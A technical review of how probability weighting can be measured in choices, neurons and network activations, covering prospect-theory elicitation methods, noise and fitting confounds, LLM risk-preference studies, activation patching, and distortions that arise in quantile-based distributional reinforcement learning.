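Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 people, of whom they kept 41, with imagined operations whose outcomes were years of life. The average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. They then asked for the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 6 years or the participant's own top value. If people weighted probabilities linearly, the answer would match the middle of the sequence, 17.0 years. The average was 15.2. A second experiment with money gave a utility curve of much the same shape, but there the certainty equivalents didn't differ significantly from the sequence. People were more risk averse about years of life than about money, and Wakker and Deneffe put this down to larger departures from expected utility rather than more sharply curved utility. (All the choices were hypothetical, and the tradeoff questions always came first.)

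### Measuring the weights

*Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui, 2000) uses a standard sequence to measure utility and then the weights, without assuming a formula for either. If the sequence runs from x₀ to x_k, the researcher sets the utility of x_j to j/k. The researcher then finds the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x_j for sure and a gamble that pays x_k with probability p and x₀ otherwise. The gamble's value is w(p), so w(p) = j/k.

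In the example, the curved-utility agent is indifferent between a sure $196 and a gamble on $484 or $100 when the chance of $484 is 1/3, so w(1/3) = 1/3. The weighting agent is indifferent between a sure $148 and a gamble on $244 or $100 when the chance of $244 is 0.577, so w(0.577) = 1/3, which is correct because 0.577² = 1/3.

*A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2000) lists Abdellaoui's results using Tversky and Kahneman's one-parameter formula, with g equal to 0.60 for gains and 0.70 for losses. These values are almost the same as the 0.61 and 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. So the inverse-S curve in people is not just a product of the formulas that researchers assumed.

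The way people give their answers can still affect the measured weights. Wakker and Deneffe also asked 20 participants for the probability that made a gamble as good as a sure number of years, which is in effect Abdellaoui's second step. Read that way, their average answers imply a weight of only 0.5 for a probability of 0.70. Wakker and Deneffe suspected that people attend too much to probabilities when they have to state one. Bleichrodt and Pinto therefore had participants answer both steps in years of life. Among the 49 students they analysed, the median weight was between 0.63 and 0.67 for a probability of 0.75, and between 0.22 and 0.25 for a probability of 0.10. More than 80% of the students showed the inverse-S pattern at both ends of the scale.

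The ranges arise because even this "parameter-free" method needs an assumption. The answers fall between points of the standard sequence, so Bleichrodt and Pinto had to interpolate their utilities. The median weight for a probability of 0.5 was 0.53 with linear interpolation and 0.46 with a fitted power function.

According to Bleichrodt and Pinto, Gonzalez and Wu (1999) instead estimated both functions at once by alternating least squares. This procedure treats the utility of each amount and the weight of each probability as separate unknowns. It holds the utilities fixed and finds the weights that best fit the data, then holds the weights fixed and finds the best utilities, and repeats until neither changes. It works without a formula for either curve but requires gambles with two prizes, because with single-prize gambles it would settle on whichever of the equivalent pairs of curves lay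 closest to its starting values.

### Tests that need no utility function

A researcher who only wants to know whether w is linear can use two tests named after choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. They test this directly because utility cancels out of the comparison.

The common-ratio test scales down the probabilities in a choice by the same factor. Kahneman and Tversky offered people 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, and then, with both probabilities divided by four, a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility predicts the same preference in both choices, but most people took the sure 3,000 in the first and the chance of 4,000 in the second. For a weighting function w, this reversal requires w(0.20)/w(0.25) to be larger than w(0.80)/w(1). With linear weighting, both ratios are 0.8. In the 1992 formula with g = 0.61, the first ratio is 0.90 and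 the second is 0.61.

The weighting agent passes this test even though its w is far from linear. When w(p) = p², both ratios are 0.64, so the agent chooses the 3,000 option each time, as does the curved-utility agent. The common-ratio test uses only single-prize gambles, so it can't detect any weighting that would produce the same choices as raising utility to a power.

The common-consequence test does better, because it includes a second prize. Both options share a chance of the same amount, and the researcher changes that amount. For example:

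- $50 for sure, or a gamble with a 40% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $50 and a 10% chance of nothing
- a 50% chance of $50, or a 40% chance of $100

The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 50% chance of $50 is replaced with nothing in both options. The curved-utility agent takes the riskier option both times. The weighting agent values the first gamble at 0.16 × $100 + (0.81 − 0.16) × $50 = $48.50, so it takes the sure $50. In the second choice, it values the chance of $50 at $12.50 and the chance of $100 at $16, so it takes the riskier option. Tversky and Kahneman's Dow Jones bets had the same structure.

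The reversal is possible because raising a chance from 90% to 100% adds more weight (1 − w(0.9) = 0.19) than raising it from 40% to 50% (0.09). With linear weighting, any 10-point increase adds the same weight. A researcher can therefore vary the size of the shared chance to see where w is steep. Wu and Gonzalez (1996), in *Curvature of the probability weighting function*, derive preference conditions for the curvature of w and test them with what they call a "ladder" procedure.

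Gambles on the same three prizes can also be plotted in a triangle. If the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, the chances of $0 and $100 determine the chance of $50, so each gamble is a single point. An expected utility agent's indifference curves (lines joining equally good gambles) are straight and parallel, and its utility function affects only their slope. Curves that bend or fan are evidence of nonlinear weighting. In the common-consequence example, the lines joining the two options in each choice are parallel, so an expected utility agent can't prefer the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other.

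Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped the preferences of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct over a triangle of gambles with these three prizes. The model chose between two gambles 3,000 times, and each gamble it chose was then paired with a new random one. Gambles that the model prefers are chosen more often, so the density of chosen gambles estimates its preferences. If the model maximised expected utility with ordinary logistic choice noise, the contours of that density would be straight and parallel.

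Zhu and colleagues made the map to find steering directions, not to test for weighting, but they also compared it with a map made by asking the model for its certainty equivalents for the same kinds of gamble. This second map was much coarser and had a different pattern. If the same utility and weighting functions produced both kinds of answer, the contours should have the same shape, because both maps show rankings of the same gambles. Smoothing and rounded answers may account for some of the difference, but it would still be risky to assume that a w measured from stated certainty equivalents also governs the model's choices.

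### When noise looks like weighting

All of these methods start from exact indifference points, but real agents answer inconsistently. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that if an agent's utility function varies from one occasion to the next, its mean certainty equivalents can look like inverse-S weighting even though every answer follows expected utility.

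For instance, suppose an agent always weights probabilities linearly but has u(x) = x² on half of its trials and u(x) = √x on the other half. It prices a 10% chance of $100 at $31.62 or $1, which averages about $16. It prices a 90% chance at $94.87 or $81, which averages about $88. An even chance averages about $48. Dividing these averages by $100 would make the agent appear to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Averaging over several training runs of the same network could have the same effect if each run produced a different utility function.

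Noise can also produce something like a common-ratio effect. Suppose the curved-utility agent makes more errors when two options are close in utility. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in utility by four. With a logistic choice rule and moderate noise, the agent might choose the 3,000 in 89% of trials in the original choice and 63% in the scaled-down one. It chooses the riskier option more often because it has become less consistent, although its underlying preference is the same.

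It's therefore safer to require the majority choice to reverse. Errors of this kind move choices towards 50% but not past it. If the utility function varies, each version implies the same choice in both problems, so the percentages should be equal. Neither kind of noise turns a majority for the 3,000 into a majority for the 4,000.

Someone who is unsure of their price may switch near the middle of a price list, such as the sets of seven sure amounts in the 1992 experiment, simply because it is the middle. If an agent with linear utility and linear weighting moves its price one fifth of the way towards the middle of a list from $0 to $100, it prices a 10% chance of $100 at $18 and a 90% chance at $82. Occasional random answers can produce the same average prices while leaving the median correct, but a pull towards the middle shifts every answer, so the median is wrong too. A researcher can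 check for this pull by using lists with different ranges, since a genuine certainty equivalent should not change when the middle of the list moves.

### Fits that look more certain than they are

Most studies of language models don't build standard sequences. They fit a power utility function and a one-parameter weighting function w to all the choices at once. The fit always returns a best pair of parameter values, but the assumed formulas may determine which pair that is. For instance, Prelec's one-parameter curve always crosses the diagonal at 0.37. When it is fitted to single-prize gambles, the estimated utility exponent is whichever one puts the crossing there, although a curve that crosses at 0.65 would fit equally well with a different exponent.

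The estimates also depend on the rule for combining outcomes. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes its model as cumulative prospect theory, but its formula weights each outcome's probability separately and adds the results. Under that rule, the weighting agent would value an even chance of $100 or $36 at $34, less than the smaller prize. Fitting this rule to two-prize gambles, which should separate utility from weighting, can therefore distort the estimates of both.

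*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice rule that makes it hard to separate probability weighting from curved utility. The probability of choosing an option is a logistic function of the difference in value, with no separate parameter for noise. The utility exponent therefore has to capture both how the model values money and how consistently it chooses, since a larger exponent makes the differences larger. An error in the exponent can then carry over into w. Wang and colleagues also check how well their fits predict the choices. For two of the seven language models they tested, the average error in the predicted choice frequencies was above 0.20 and the fit was barely better than guessing, although the parameters for one of the two look ordinary.

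Researchers can find such problems in advance with parameter recovery. They simulate an agent whose u, w and noise they know, give it the gambles they plan to use, and fit its choices with their usual procedure. If the fit doesn't recover the known values, its estimates for a real agent can't be trusted either. Simulating the weighting agent on single-prize gambles would expose the confound. An exponent of 1 on the prize and 2 on the probability fits perfectly, but so do 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 and 1.5. With noise, the estimates scatter along the line where the probability exponent is twice the prize exponent, so their errors are correlated. Separate error bars don't show this correlation. Adding two-prize gambles should bring the estimates closer to a single point.

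The simulations should cover a range of true parameter values and include agents that don't fit the assumed model. An expected utility agent with a varying utility function is especially useful, because it shows how often the procedure reports an inverse-S curve when there is none. Wang and colleagues ran a narrower simulation to get their confidence intervals: they simulated choices from the fitted model and estimated the parameters again. This shows how much the estimates vary if the model is right, but not what happens if it is wrong.

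Bleichrodt and Pinto built each answer into the next question, so errors could carry forward. To test the effect, they simulated their experiment 1,000 times with response errors of about 5%, and the resulting errors in the group's weights had a standard deviation of at most 4.8% of the weight. If the participants' errors are independent, the error for one person is about seven times larger, or roughly 0.08 on a weight of 0.24. A single trained agent is more like one participant than the group, so researchers need to question it repeatedly, which helps only if its errors vary from one answer to the next.

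### Complications with language models

A language model may choose an option because of its position or label. If the risky gamble is always option A and the model favours A, the model will look risk seeking. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order for each choice. If the bias is equally strong in both orders, averaging over them restores the correct indifference point. The model will still look less consistent than it is, because the bias pushes its choices in opposite directions in the two orders. A fit that includes noise should therefore account for position explicitly.

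Some models don't answer consistently enough to have an indifference point. Ross and colleagues required a model to have a single switching point, accepting every amount above it and rejecting every amount below. Only two of their nine models passed, so the study's weighting curves describe only those two. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports that, on a similar list, GPT-4o often misread the size of sure amounts when the gamble had a negative expected value. When the prompt also gave it a personality, it often accepted or rejected every amount. Asking the model to state its certainty equivalent directly gave more stable answers, but a stated value may not agree with the model's choices.

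Wording is another variable that human experiments can usually hold fixed. When Wang and colleagues replaced numerical probabilities with expressions such as "highly likely", matched according to how the model interpreted them, the fitted parameters changed. A weighting function that holds for only one phrasing may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

Famous gambles are also a weak test because a model may have memorised the human result, or the textbook explanation of why it is irrational. The choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, for example, appears throughout the literature on prospect theory, often with the human result next to it. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* recommends procedurally generated prompts to reduce memorisation in psychological tests. An Allais-type test can follow this advice by changing the amounts and probabilities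 while keeping the same structure. If a model reverses its preference on the original numbers but not on the new ones, the reversal is more likely due to memorisation than to probability weighting.

Language models can also calculate expected values. A model that writes out "0.1 × 100 = 10" and compares the result with the sure amount will show linear weighting and linear utility, however it represents 10% internally. Wang and colleagues let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason step by step but told them not to calculate expected values. The models could still do other kinds of arithmetic, and the instruction itself changes the behaviour under study. Testing the same gambles with and without written reasoning would show how much of the measured w depends on the calculation.

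### Where the weight is computed

A researcher can conclude that w is not linear if a learned agent passes every check: its standard sequence has equal steps, its majority choices reverse in the common-consequence test, the simulations recover the right parameters, and the results hold for new amounts and different wordings. The researcher may even know the shape of w precisely.

The weighting agent's w(0.5) = 0.25 could still come from the encoding, the decoded estimate or the weighting step. Networks that differ only in which of these steps distorts the probability would make the same choices in every gamble described here, because each choice depends only on the final weights and utilities. Testing more gambles would measure w more accurately but wouldn't show which step produced it.

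## Testing activations for a distorted probability code

To find the step at which a network distorts probability, researchers have to look at its activations. A probe trained to predict p can correct a distortion that the network itself does not correct. Even if the probe recovers 10% whenever the prompt states a 10% chance, the network may still represent that probability in distorted form.

### Why an accurate probe proves little

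Suppose one unit stores p² and another stores p(1 − p). Neither is linear in p, but they add up to p, so a linear probe can predict p perfectly. If only the first unit affects the network's choices, the network will still behave like the weighting agent with w(p) = p².

A probe can also recover p accurately from a single distorted unit. If a unit's activation equals Tversky and Kahneman's w(p) with g = 0.61, the best straight line from that activation to p explains 99% of the variance over the nine probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, with a largest error of about 0.05. The probe would look nearly perfect even if the network treated a 90% chance as 71%.

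In many experiments the fit is even less informative, because there are far more activations than stimuli. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted probes to 26 numbers, each represented by 4,096 activations, and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer. With that many coefficients, a linear probe can fit any labels, including w(p) or random numbers. Testing the probe on held-out probabilities would show whether it had been fitted to random labels, but wouldn't distinguish p from w(p), because both change smoothly and a probe trained on either can interpolate.

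High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network learned anything about the variable. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two variables through untrained networks with random weights. Once a network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. They propose also running a reverse regression, which predicts the activations from the variables. At 1,024 units, the variables explained 99% of the variance in the activations of a network trained to output them with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in an untrained one. The reverse regression measures how much of the activity is linear in the variable, but it can't identify distortion because, as Kutluozen and colleagues note, a variable encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low. A log-odds code can score lower because it is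 curved, even if the network decodes it without error.

Researchers have standard controls for overly flexible probes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes control tasks, in which the same probe is trained on an artificial target, such as an arbitrary label for each input. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shuffles the targets to measure how much a decoder can fit when the data have no structure, and uses networks with random weights as a reference. A study of probability codes needs these controls too, but they only help establish that p is present, and a code that passes them could still be any monotone function of p.

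### What distances between activations can show

Researchers can measure the distances between activations for different probabilities instead of fitting a probe. Representational similarity analysis compares the table of pairwise distances with the one a theory predicts. Multidimensional scaling places the probabilities on a line or a plane so that their spacing matches the measured distances as closely as possible. Both methods can reveal curvature in the code. In a code proportional to p, 1% and 11% are as far apart as 45% and 55%. In a log-odds code, the first pair is about six times as far apart as the second.

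However, the result depends on how the researcher defines distance. Suppose one unit stores 3p and another always has the value 1. This code is linear in Euclidean (straight-line) distance, because each 10-point step in probability covers 0.3. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between activation vectors, not their lengths. The angle changes by 17 degrees between 0% and 10%, but by only 2 degrees between 90% and 100%, so the same code looks strongly compressed. Subtracting the average activation first would change the angles but not the Euclidean distances. Many language models rescale each activation vector before the next layer reads it, so it isn't obvious which measure is closer to what the network uses.

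Cacioli used both measures to study how language models represent numbers, and the results agreed. But he points out that any smooth, monotone compression would have given similar correlations. The method can therefore show that a code is compressed but not which curve it follows, and two candidates for a probability code, such as log-odds and w(p), may be hard to tell apart.

The choice of layer also matters, because in the same study the layers with the clearest geometry were not the ones where changing the activations had the most specific effect on the model's answers. Distances between prompts also depend on features other than probability, such as shared digits. Even a reliable curve would not establish that the code is distorted, because that depends on how the network decodes it, which the curve does not show.

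### Neurons that follow prospect theory

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with recordings from monkeys. The most direct precedent is *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, by Yuri Imaizumi and colleagues. They trained two macaques for ten months to read pie charts in which green segments showed an amount of liquid, from 0.1 to 1.0 ml, and blue segments showed the probability of getting it, from 0.1 to 1.0. Ten amounts crossed with ten probabilities gave 100 lotteries, and the monkeys made about 64,000 choices between pairs of them. In separate trials, the monkeys looked at one lottery for 2.5 seconds without making a choice while the researchers recorded from single neurons. The 686 recorded neurons were in the dorsal and ventral striatum and the central and medial orbitofrontal cortex, all regions involved in reward.

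Imaizumi and colleagues kept the neurons whose firing rate rose with both probability and amount, or fell with both, as a signal of value should. There were 164 of these, or 24%. To each they fitted

R = g · w(p) · u(m) + b

where R is the firing rate, m the amount, g the strength of the response and b the baseline rate. Utility was m^α and the weighting function was exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ), which is Prelec's formula with an extra parameter δ. They compared this with a one-parameter weighting function, with linear weighting, and with plain expected value. The full model described the activity best in both parts of the striatum and in the central orbitofrontal cortex. In the medial orbitofrontal cortex, no model clearly won.

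The neurons had different weighting functions. In the largest cluster, with 48% of the fitted signals, w was S-shaped, and the average parameters imply a weight of almost zero for a 10% chance and 0.61 for an even chance. In the next largest, with 29%, w was concave. The researchers then tested whether this mixture could produce the monkeys' choices. They added the average responses of the clusters that mostly rose with value, subtracted those that mostly fell, set negative totals to zero, and used a logistic rule to choose between two lotteries based on their totals. When they fitted prospect theory to 40,000 simulated choices, the utility and weighting functions were both concave, as they were for the real monkeys. An even chance had a weight of about 0.76 in the simulation and about 0.7 in each monkey's own choices.

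This shows that value-related activity can be nonlinear in probability when the animal isn't choosing, so random errors in choosing can't explain the curve. It also shows that a simple combination of these signals would produce choices much like the monkeys'.

The fitted signal doesn't show a distorted code for probability, since it already combines probability with payoff. Probability affected the firing of 305 neurons in at least one part of the viewing period, but Imaizumi and colleagues further analysed only the activity that also varied in the same direction with the payoff amount. If the monkeys had a separate probability code, it would be in the activity that the model left out.

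The shape of w is also less certain than the fits suggest. A neuron that fires in proportion to the square of expected value would fit p² × m², although nothing has distorted the probability. The monkeys' choices have a related problem, because every lottery had a single prize. Raising both functions to a power multiplies α and δ by that power and leaves γ alone. For one monkey, the published fit was α = 0.80, δ = 0.57 and γ = 1.43. Multiplying α and δ by 1.75 gives a convex utility function and an S-shaped w that rank all 100 lotteries in the same order. Only the assumed form of the choice noise favours the two concave functions. (Since γ is not 1 in either version, some nonlinear weighting remains.)

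### Neurons that code probability alone

Other recordings show activity that varies with probability separately from value, but they provide little evidence about the shape of that relationship. O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, found that 21 of the 126 neurons that responded to their cues coded reward probability, and 13 of those 21 coded neither expected value nor risk. The cues had only two probabilities, 0.5 and 1, so the data can't show whether the relationship is curved.

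Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025), in *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, showed monkeys a cue for the probability of reward and then a separate cue for the amount. The probability cue was either a coloured pattern or a circle divided into sectors. Of 483 neurons in the amygdala, 148 coded probability, and 70 of these did so in the same direction for both types of probability cue. These responses could still signal value, since a higher probability raises the expected value of the coming reward. But some of the neurons did not respond to the amount when it appeared, which is better evidence for a probability code. The experiment used three levels of probability, still too few to measure a weighting function.

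*Activity in Inferior Parietal and Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (d'Acremont, Fornari and Bossaerts, 2013) found a brain imaging signal in people that increased linearly with the probability of a stimulus, whatever its payoff. The participants had learned the probabilities from repeated samples, and their choices indicated unbiased estimates, so the undistorted signal came with no distortion in behaviour to explain. *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory* (Yang, Li and Stuphorn, 2022) found inverse-S probability weighting in the choices of two monkeys, but the prospect-theory variables it reports in the neurons are the reference point and the values of gains and losses.

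### A proposed test for artificial agents

With an artificial agent, researchers can record every activation, repeat any trial exactly and replace one activation with another. The test described here is a proposal. Most of its steps have precedents, though mainly in animals or for quantities other than probability, and none of the studies above combines them.

The researcher first measures u and w from the agent's choices, then records activations for gambles that combine each of many probabilities with each of many payoffs, as in the monkeys' 100 lotteries. The payoffs need to vary because, with a fixed prize, a code for p looks like a code for expected value. The probabilities should also lie on both sides of 0.5. A gamble's variance rises with p below 0.5 and falls above it, so testing only one side could confuse probability with risk. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect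 Marginal Utility* used a single probability, which isolates utility well but can't measure w.

Next, the researcher looks for activations that vary with p but not with the payoff x. The response to p has to be the same at every payoff. Averaging over payoffs can't show this, because the average of w(p) × u(x) also rises with p. If a unit codes value and utility is linear, raising the chance from 10% to 20% changes its activation ten times as much for a $100 prize as for a $10 prize. In a separate probability code, the two changes are equal. They are also equal in a unit that stores the logarithm of value, ln w(p) + ln u(x), so the researcher also checks that the activation at a fixed p doesn't change with x. Value signals are a realistic source of confusion, since *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that linear probes can predict a language model's preferences among outcomes from its activations.

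Subtracting everything that a linear regression on x predicts can leave information about the payoff in the activations. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a linear projection removed chemical composition from the activations of networks that model atoms, after which a linear probe could no longer predict average atomic mass. Boosted decision trees still could, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. Similarly, a supposedly payoff-free code might still contain payoffs in a form that later layers can use.

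If the code represents probability, it should then generalise across formats. "10%", "0.1", "1 in 10" and a list of ten outcomes with one win should all produce similar activations. The amygdala recordings, which used two types of cue, are a precedent for this test. The code should also appear in tasks with no payoff, such as judging which of two events is more likely. As a control, the researcher can use prompts such as "10% of $100 for certain". If the activations are the same there, they represent the percentage and not a probability. A reinforcement learning agent may have no task without payoffs, unless its designers also trained it to predict something such as the next outcome.

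The evidence so far is correlational, so the next step is activation patching. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) measures a patch's effect by how far it moves the output towards that of the run that supplied the activations. To apply this measure to a gamble, suppose the log-odds of choosing it over a fixed sure sum are −1 when the chance of winning is 10% and +1 when it is 20%. If patching the code for 20% into the 10% prompt gives log-odds of 0.6, the patch has moved the log-odds 80% of the way from −1 to +1.

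The researcher repeats this for many pairs of probabilities and compares the patched prices with those the behavioural w predicts. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) provide a partial precedent in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, where they quantitatively compared neural responses with monkeys' preferences. Responses to the probability and amount cues became equal where the monkeys were indifferent between the options. However, those responses encoded value, and the comparison did not involve intervening on the neurons.

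### What each hypothesis predicts

Patching the probability code from one gamble into another shows that the code affects choices, but not where the distortion occurs. If the code for 20% replaces the code for 10%, the agent should price the gamble as it would price a 20% chance, whether the code itself is distorted or a later step applies the weighting. To distinguish these two cases, the researcher also has to patch the code into a task that needs a probability but has no payoff.

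One such task is to estimate how many wins to expect in 200 tries, which the model can't do by copying the number in the prompt. Suppose the prompt gives a 30% chance of winning and the researcher patches in the code from a gamble with a 10% chance. Assuming the rest of the network reads the code correctly, the answer should be about 20 if the code is accurate and about 38 if it represents 10% as 19%.

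The table gives predictions for agents that all seem to overvalue a 10% chance of $100. The weighting agents use the 1992 function with g = 0.61 and linear utility. The curved-utility agent has u(x) = x^1.39, and the noisy agent gives a random answer one time in five.

| Hypothesis | Price of a 10% chance of $100 | Price after patching in the code for 20% | Wins expected in 200 tries, after patching in the code for 10% |
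|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted code | $19 | $26 | 38 |
| Correct code, later weighting | $19 | $26 | 20 |
| Curved utility | $19 | $31 | 20 |
| Noisy choice | Mean $18, median $10 | Mean $26, median $20 | Mean 36, median 20 |

In practice, only the medians distinguish the noisy agent from the agent with a distorted code. Curved utility and inverse-S weighting already lead to different prices for other gambles, and the tradeoff method can confirm the difference.

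An answer of 38 could still have other explanations. Tong and colleagues contrast theories that attribute human probability distortion to noisy encoding with theories that attribute it to the response stage, where answers shift away from the ends of the scale. A language model's answers could likewise shift towards the middle of the 0 to 200 range. Asking the model whether to expect more than 30 wins, and varying that threshold, would help detect this.

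The code might also be accurate, with the distortion coming from a faulty decoder shared by every task tested. Patching activations at successive layers could reveal an earlier code that the network decodes correctly in some other task. If there is no such task, there may be no practical difference between a distorted code and an accurate one that the whole network decodes incorrectly.

If the patch has no effect on the expected number of wins, this part of the test is inconclusive, because a language model might use one code for likelihood when it gambles and another for the exact digits when it does arithmetic. The arithmetic would then give no evidence about the code the model uses for gambles.

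### Checking that the patch does what it should

An incomplete patch can produce the same answer as a distorted code. In the example, the original prompt implies 60 wins and a correct code for 10% implies 20. If the patch moves the answer only 55% of the way, the answer will be 38. This could happen if the original "30%" still reaches later layers from another position in the prompt. Patching the same code into prompts with probabilities above and below 10% can separate the two explanations. In a prompt that states a 5% chance, the same incomplete patch of a correct code would give about 16 wins, while a complete patch of the distorted code would give 38 again.

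Patching the code from one 10% gamble into another 10% gamble with different wording should not change the model's price for the gamble. After any patch, the model should still report the original prize when asked. If the reported prize changes, the patch has carried information about payoffs.

The effect also has to be larger than that of shifting activations in an arbitrary direction. Cacioli shifted activations along a direction that predicted numerical size and along ten random directions. In one model, the number direction changed the answers about four times as much as the random ones at an early layer, but only 1.2 times as much at a late layer. With ten random directions, the chosen direction would have the largest effect by chance one time in eleven, so a stricter test needs more of them. Random directions may also be too weak a control, because many of them barely affect anything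 the network uses. A stricter control is a direction from a probe trained on shuffled probabilities, scaled so that the activations normally vary as much along it as along the probability direction.

Finally, a patch can put the network in a state that no real input produces. If the activations for different probabilities lie on a curve, moving them along a probe's straight direction takes them off that curve, and the network's response there may have little to do with probability. Copying activations from a real prompt is safer than adding a multiple of a direction, but it can still create an unusual combination in which half the network's activity indicates 10% and the other half 20%. The researcher can measure how far the patched activations are from any that occur naturally, and check whether later layers respond as they do to a real 20% prompt. If the patch changes the agent's price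 for a gamble but the later activations look unlike those for any real gamble, the price change is weak evidence about the agent's probability code.

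## Distributional reinforcement learning: a learned return distribution and a distortion applied to it

Researchers need tests on activations because they usually don't know where a network's distortion comes from. In some distributional reinforcement learning agents, they do know, because a programmer added it. The network learns the probability of each possible total reward, and a separate function sets how much each possibility counts when the agent picks an action. In principle, this is the clearest case of probabilities being represented accurately and weighted later. But the format in which the network represents the probabilities can introduce unintended distortions, and the programmed distortion can change what the network learns.

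### From an average to a distribution

A return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Many agents learn only the average return Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. They rely on the Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) equals the average immediate reward plus γ times the average Q of whatever comes next. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the whole distribution of returns, and its version of the equation is

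Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

where Z is the random return, R is the immediate reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution.

For example, an action might pay $5 now and then, half the time, lead to a state with a 10% chance of $100. Otherwise the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the return is $95 with probability 0.05 and $5 with probability 0.95. The equation shrinks and shifts the payoffs, but it combines the probabilities by ordinary multiplication, so it contains no weighting function.

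To learn Z, the agent takes a step, adds the reward to its own discounted predictions for the next state, and moves its current prediction towards the result. Using its own predictions as targets is called bootstrapping. The learned distribution describes randomness in the environment, not the agent's ignorance, so an agent that has tried a gamble only a few times can have a precise but wrong distribution.

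A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so a programmer has to choose a format. An early algorithm, C51, fixes a set of possible returns and learns a probability for each. Its outputs are probabilities, so a researcher can check whether it gives $100 a probability of 0.10 or 0.19. The network in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) instead learns N returns and gives each a fixed probability of 1/N.

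### Quantile regression

The quantile at level τ is the return that the agent stays at or below with probability τ. To learn it, the network makes a prediction θ, compares it with a sampled return z, and pays a penalty:

- τ × (z − θ) if the sample is above the prediction
- (1 − τ) × (θ − z) if the sample is below it

At level 0.9, predicting $1 too little costs 0.9 and predicting $1 too much costs 0.1. The prediction therefore rises until only 10% of samples exceed it, where the upward pull (0.9 × 0.1) equals the downward pull (0.1 × 0.9). In effect, the network learns at different rates from good and bad surprises, an idea that neuroscientists have also applied to dopamine neurons. (The text of the 2017 paper assigns the two weights the other way round, but its formula matches the one here.)

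For a network with N outputs, the best quantile levels are the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. Dabney and colleagues prove that these levels minimise the area between the true cumulative curve and the network's staircase approximation of it.

The programmer assigns each output a cumulative probability, called its level, and the network supplies the return at that level, so none of the outputs is itself a probability. A 10% chance of $100 appears as a jump from $0 to $100 at level 0.9. If this kind of agent represented the 10% as 19%, the jump would come at 0.81 instead.

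### A distortion from having too few levels

With five outputs, the quantile levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the agent learns these quantiles perfectly and acts on their average, it values single-prize gambles as follows.

| Chance of $100 | Outputs, from level 0.1 to 0.9 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0, $0, $0, $0, $0 | $0 |
| 15% | $0, $0, $0, $0, $100 | $20 |
| 20% | $0, $0, $0, $0, $100 | $20 |
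| 95% | $100, $100, $100, $100, $100 | $100 |

An observer fitting a weighting function to this agent's choices would conclude that it ignores a 5% chance, overweights a 15% chance and treats a 95% chance as certain, although nobody programmed these distortions. The network's outputs for 15% and 20% chances are identical, so no readout of them can distinguish the two gambles, although earlier layers might still do so. At a 10% chance, every prediction between $0 and $100 at level 0.9 has the same expected penalty, so training could leave the gamble's value anywhere from $0 to $20.

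Using more levels reduces the problem, and with 200 of them only chances below 0.25% disappear. But the rounding happens at every bootstrapped step, so the agent's apparent weighting also depends on how the environment splits a chance across steps. The five-output agent values a 9% chance of $100 at $0 if it comes in one step. Suppose it comes instead as a 60% chance of reaching a state with a 15% chance of $100. The agent stores the 15% as 20% in the later state, so the target for the earlier state is 0.6 × 20% = 12%, which rounds up to 20%, and the agent values the same 9% chance at $20.

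Dabney and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the Bellman update followed by this rounding converges to a single answer. Learning is therefore stable, but the answer includes rounding error.

### A distortion from smoothing the loss

The quantile penalty has a sharp corner at zero error, which the 2017 paper suggests might hurt the training of neural networks. The paper's alternative, the quantile Huber loss, squares errors smaller than a threshold κ and penalizes larger ones linearly, as before. With this loss, the agent's median score across Atari games, as a percentage of a human player's, was 33 points above C51's.

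If every error is smaller than κ, however, the predictions are no longer quantiles. For a chance p of $1, with κ set to $1, the prediction at level τ settles at

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)(1 − τ))

For a 10% chance, the five predictions are about $0.01, $0.05, $0.10, $0.21 and $0.50. Their average is $0.17, so the agent overvalues the gamble by 70%. It values a 90% chance at $0.83. This is inverse-S weighting, and adding more levels doesn't remove it. With levels spread over the whole range, the agent values the 10% chance at about $0.18.

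The code has lost no information, and its prediction at level 0.5 is exactly $0.10, the correct expected value. The error comes from a readout that averages the outputs as if they were quantiles. It shrinks when prizes are much larger than κ, because the predictions are then close to true quantiles. A researcher who finds an inverse-S curve in such an agent should therefore repeat the test with larger rewards before looking for other explanations.

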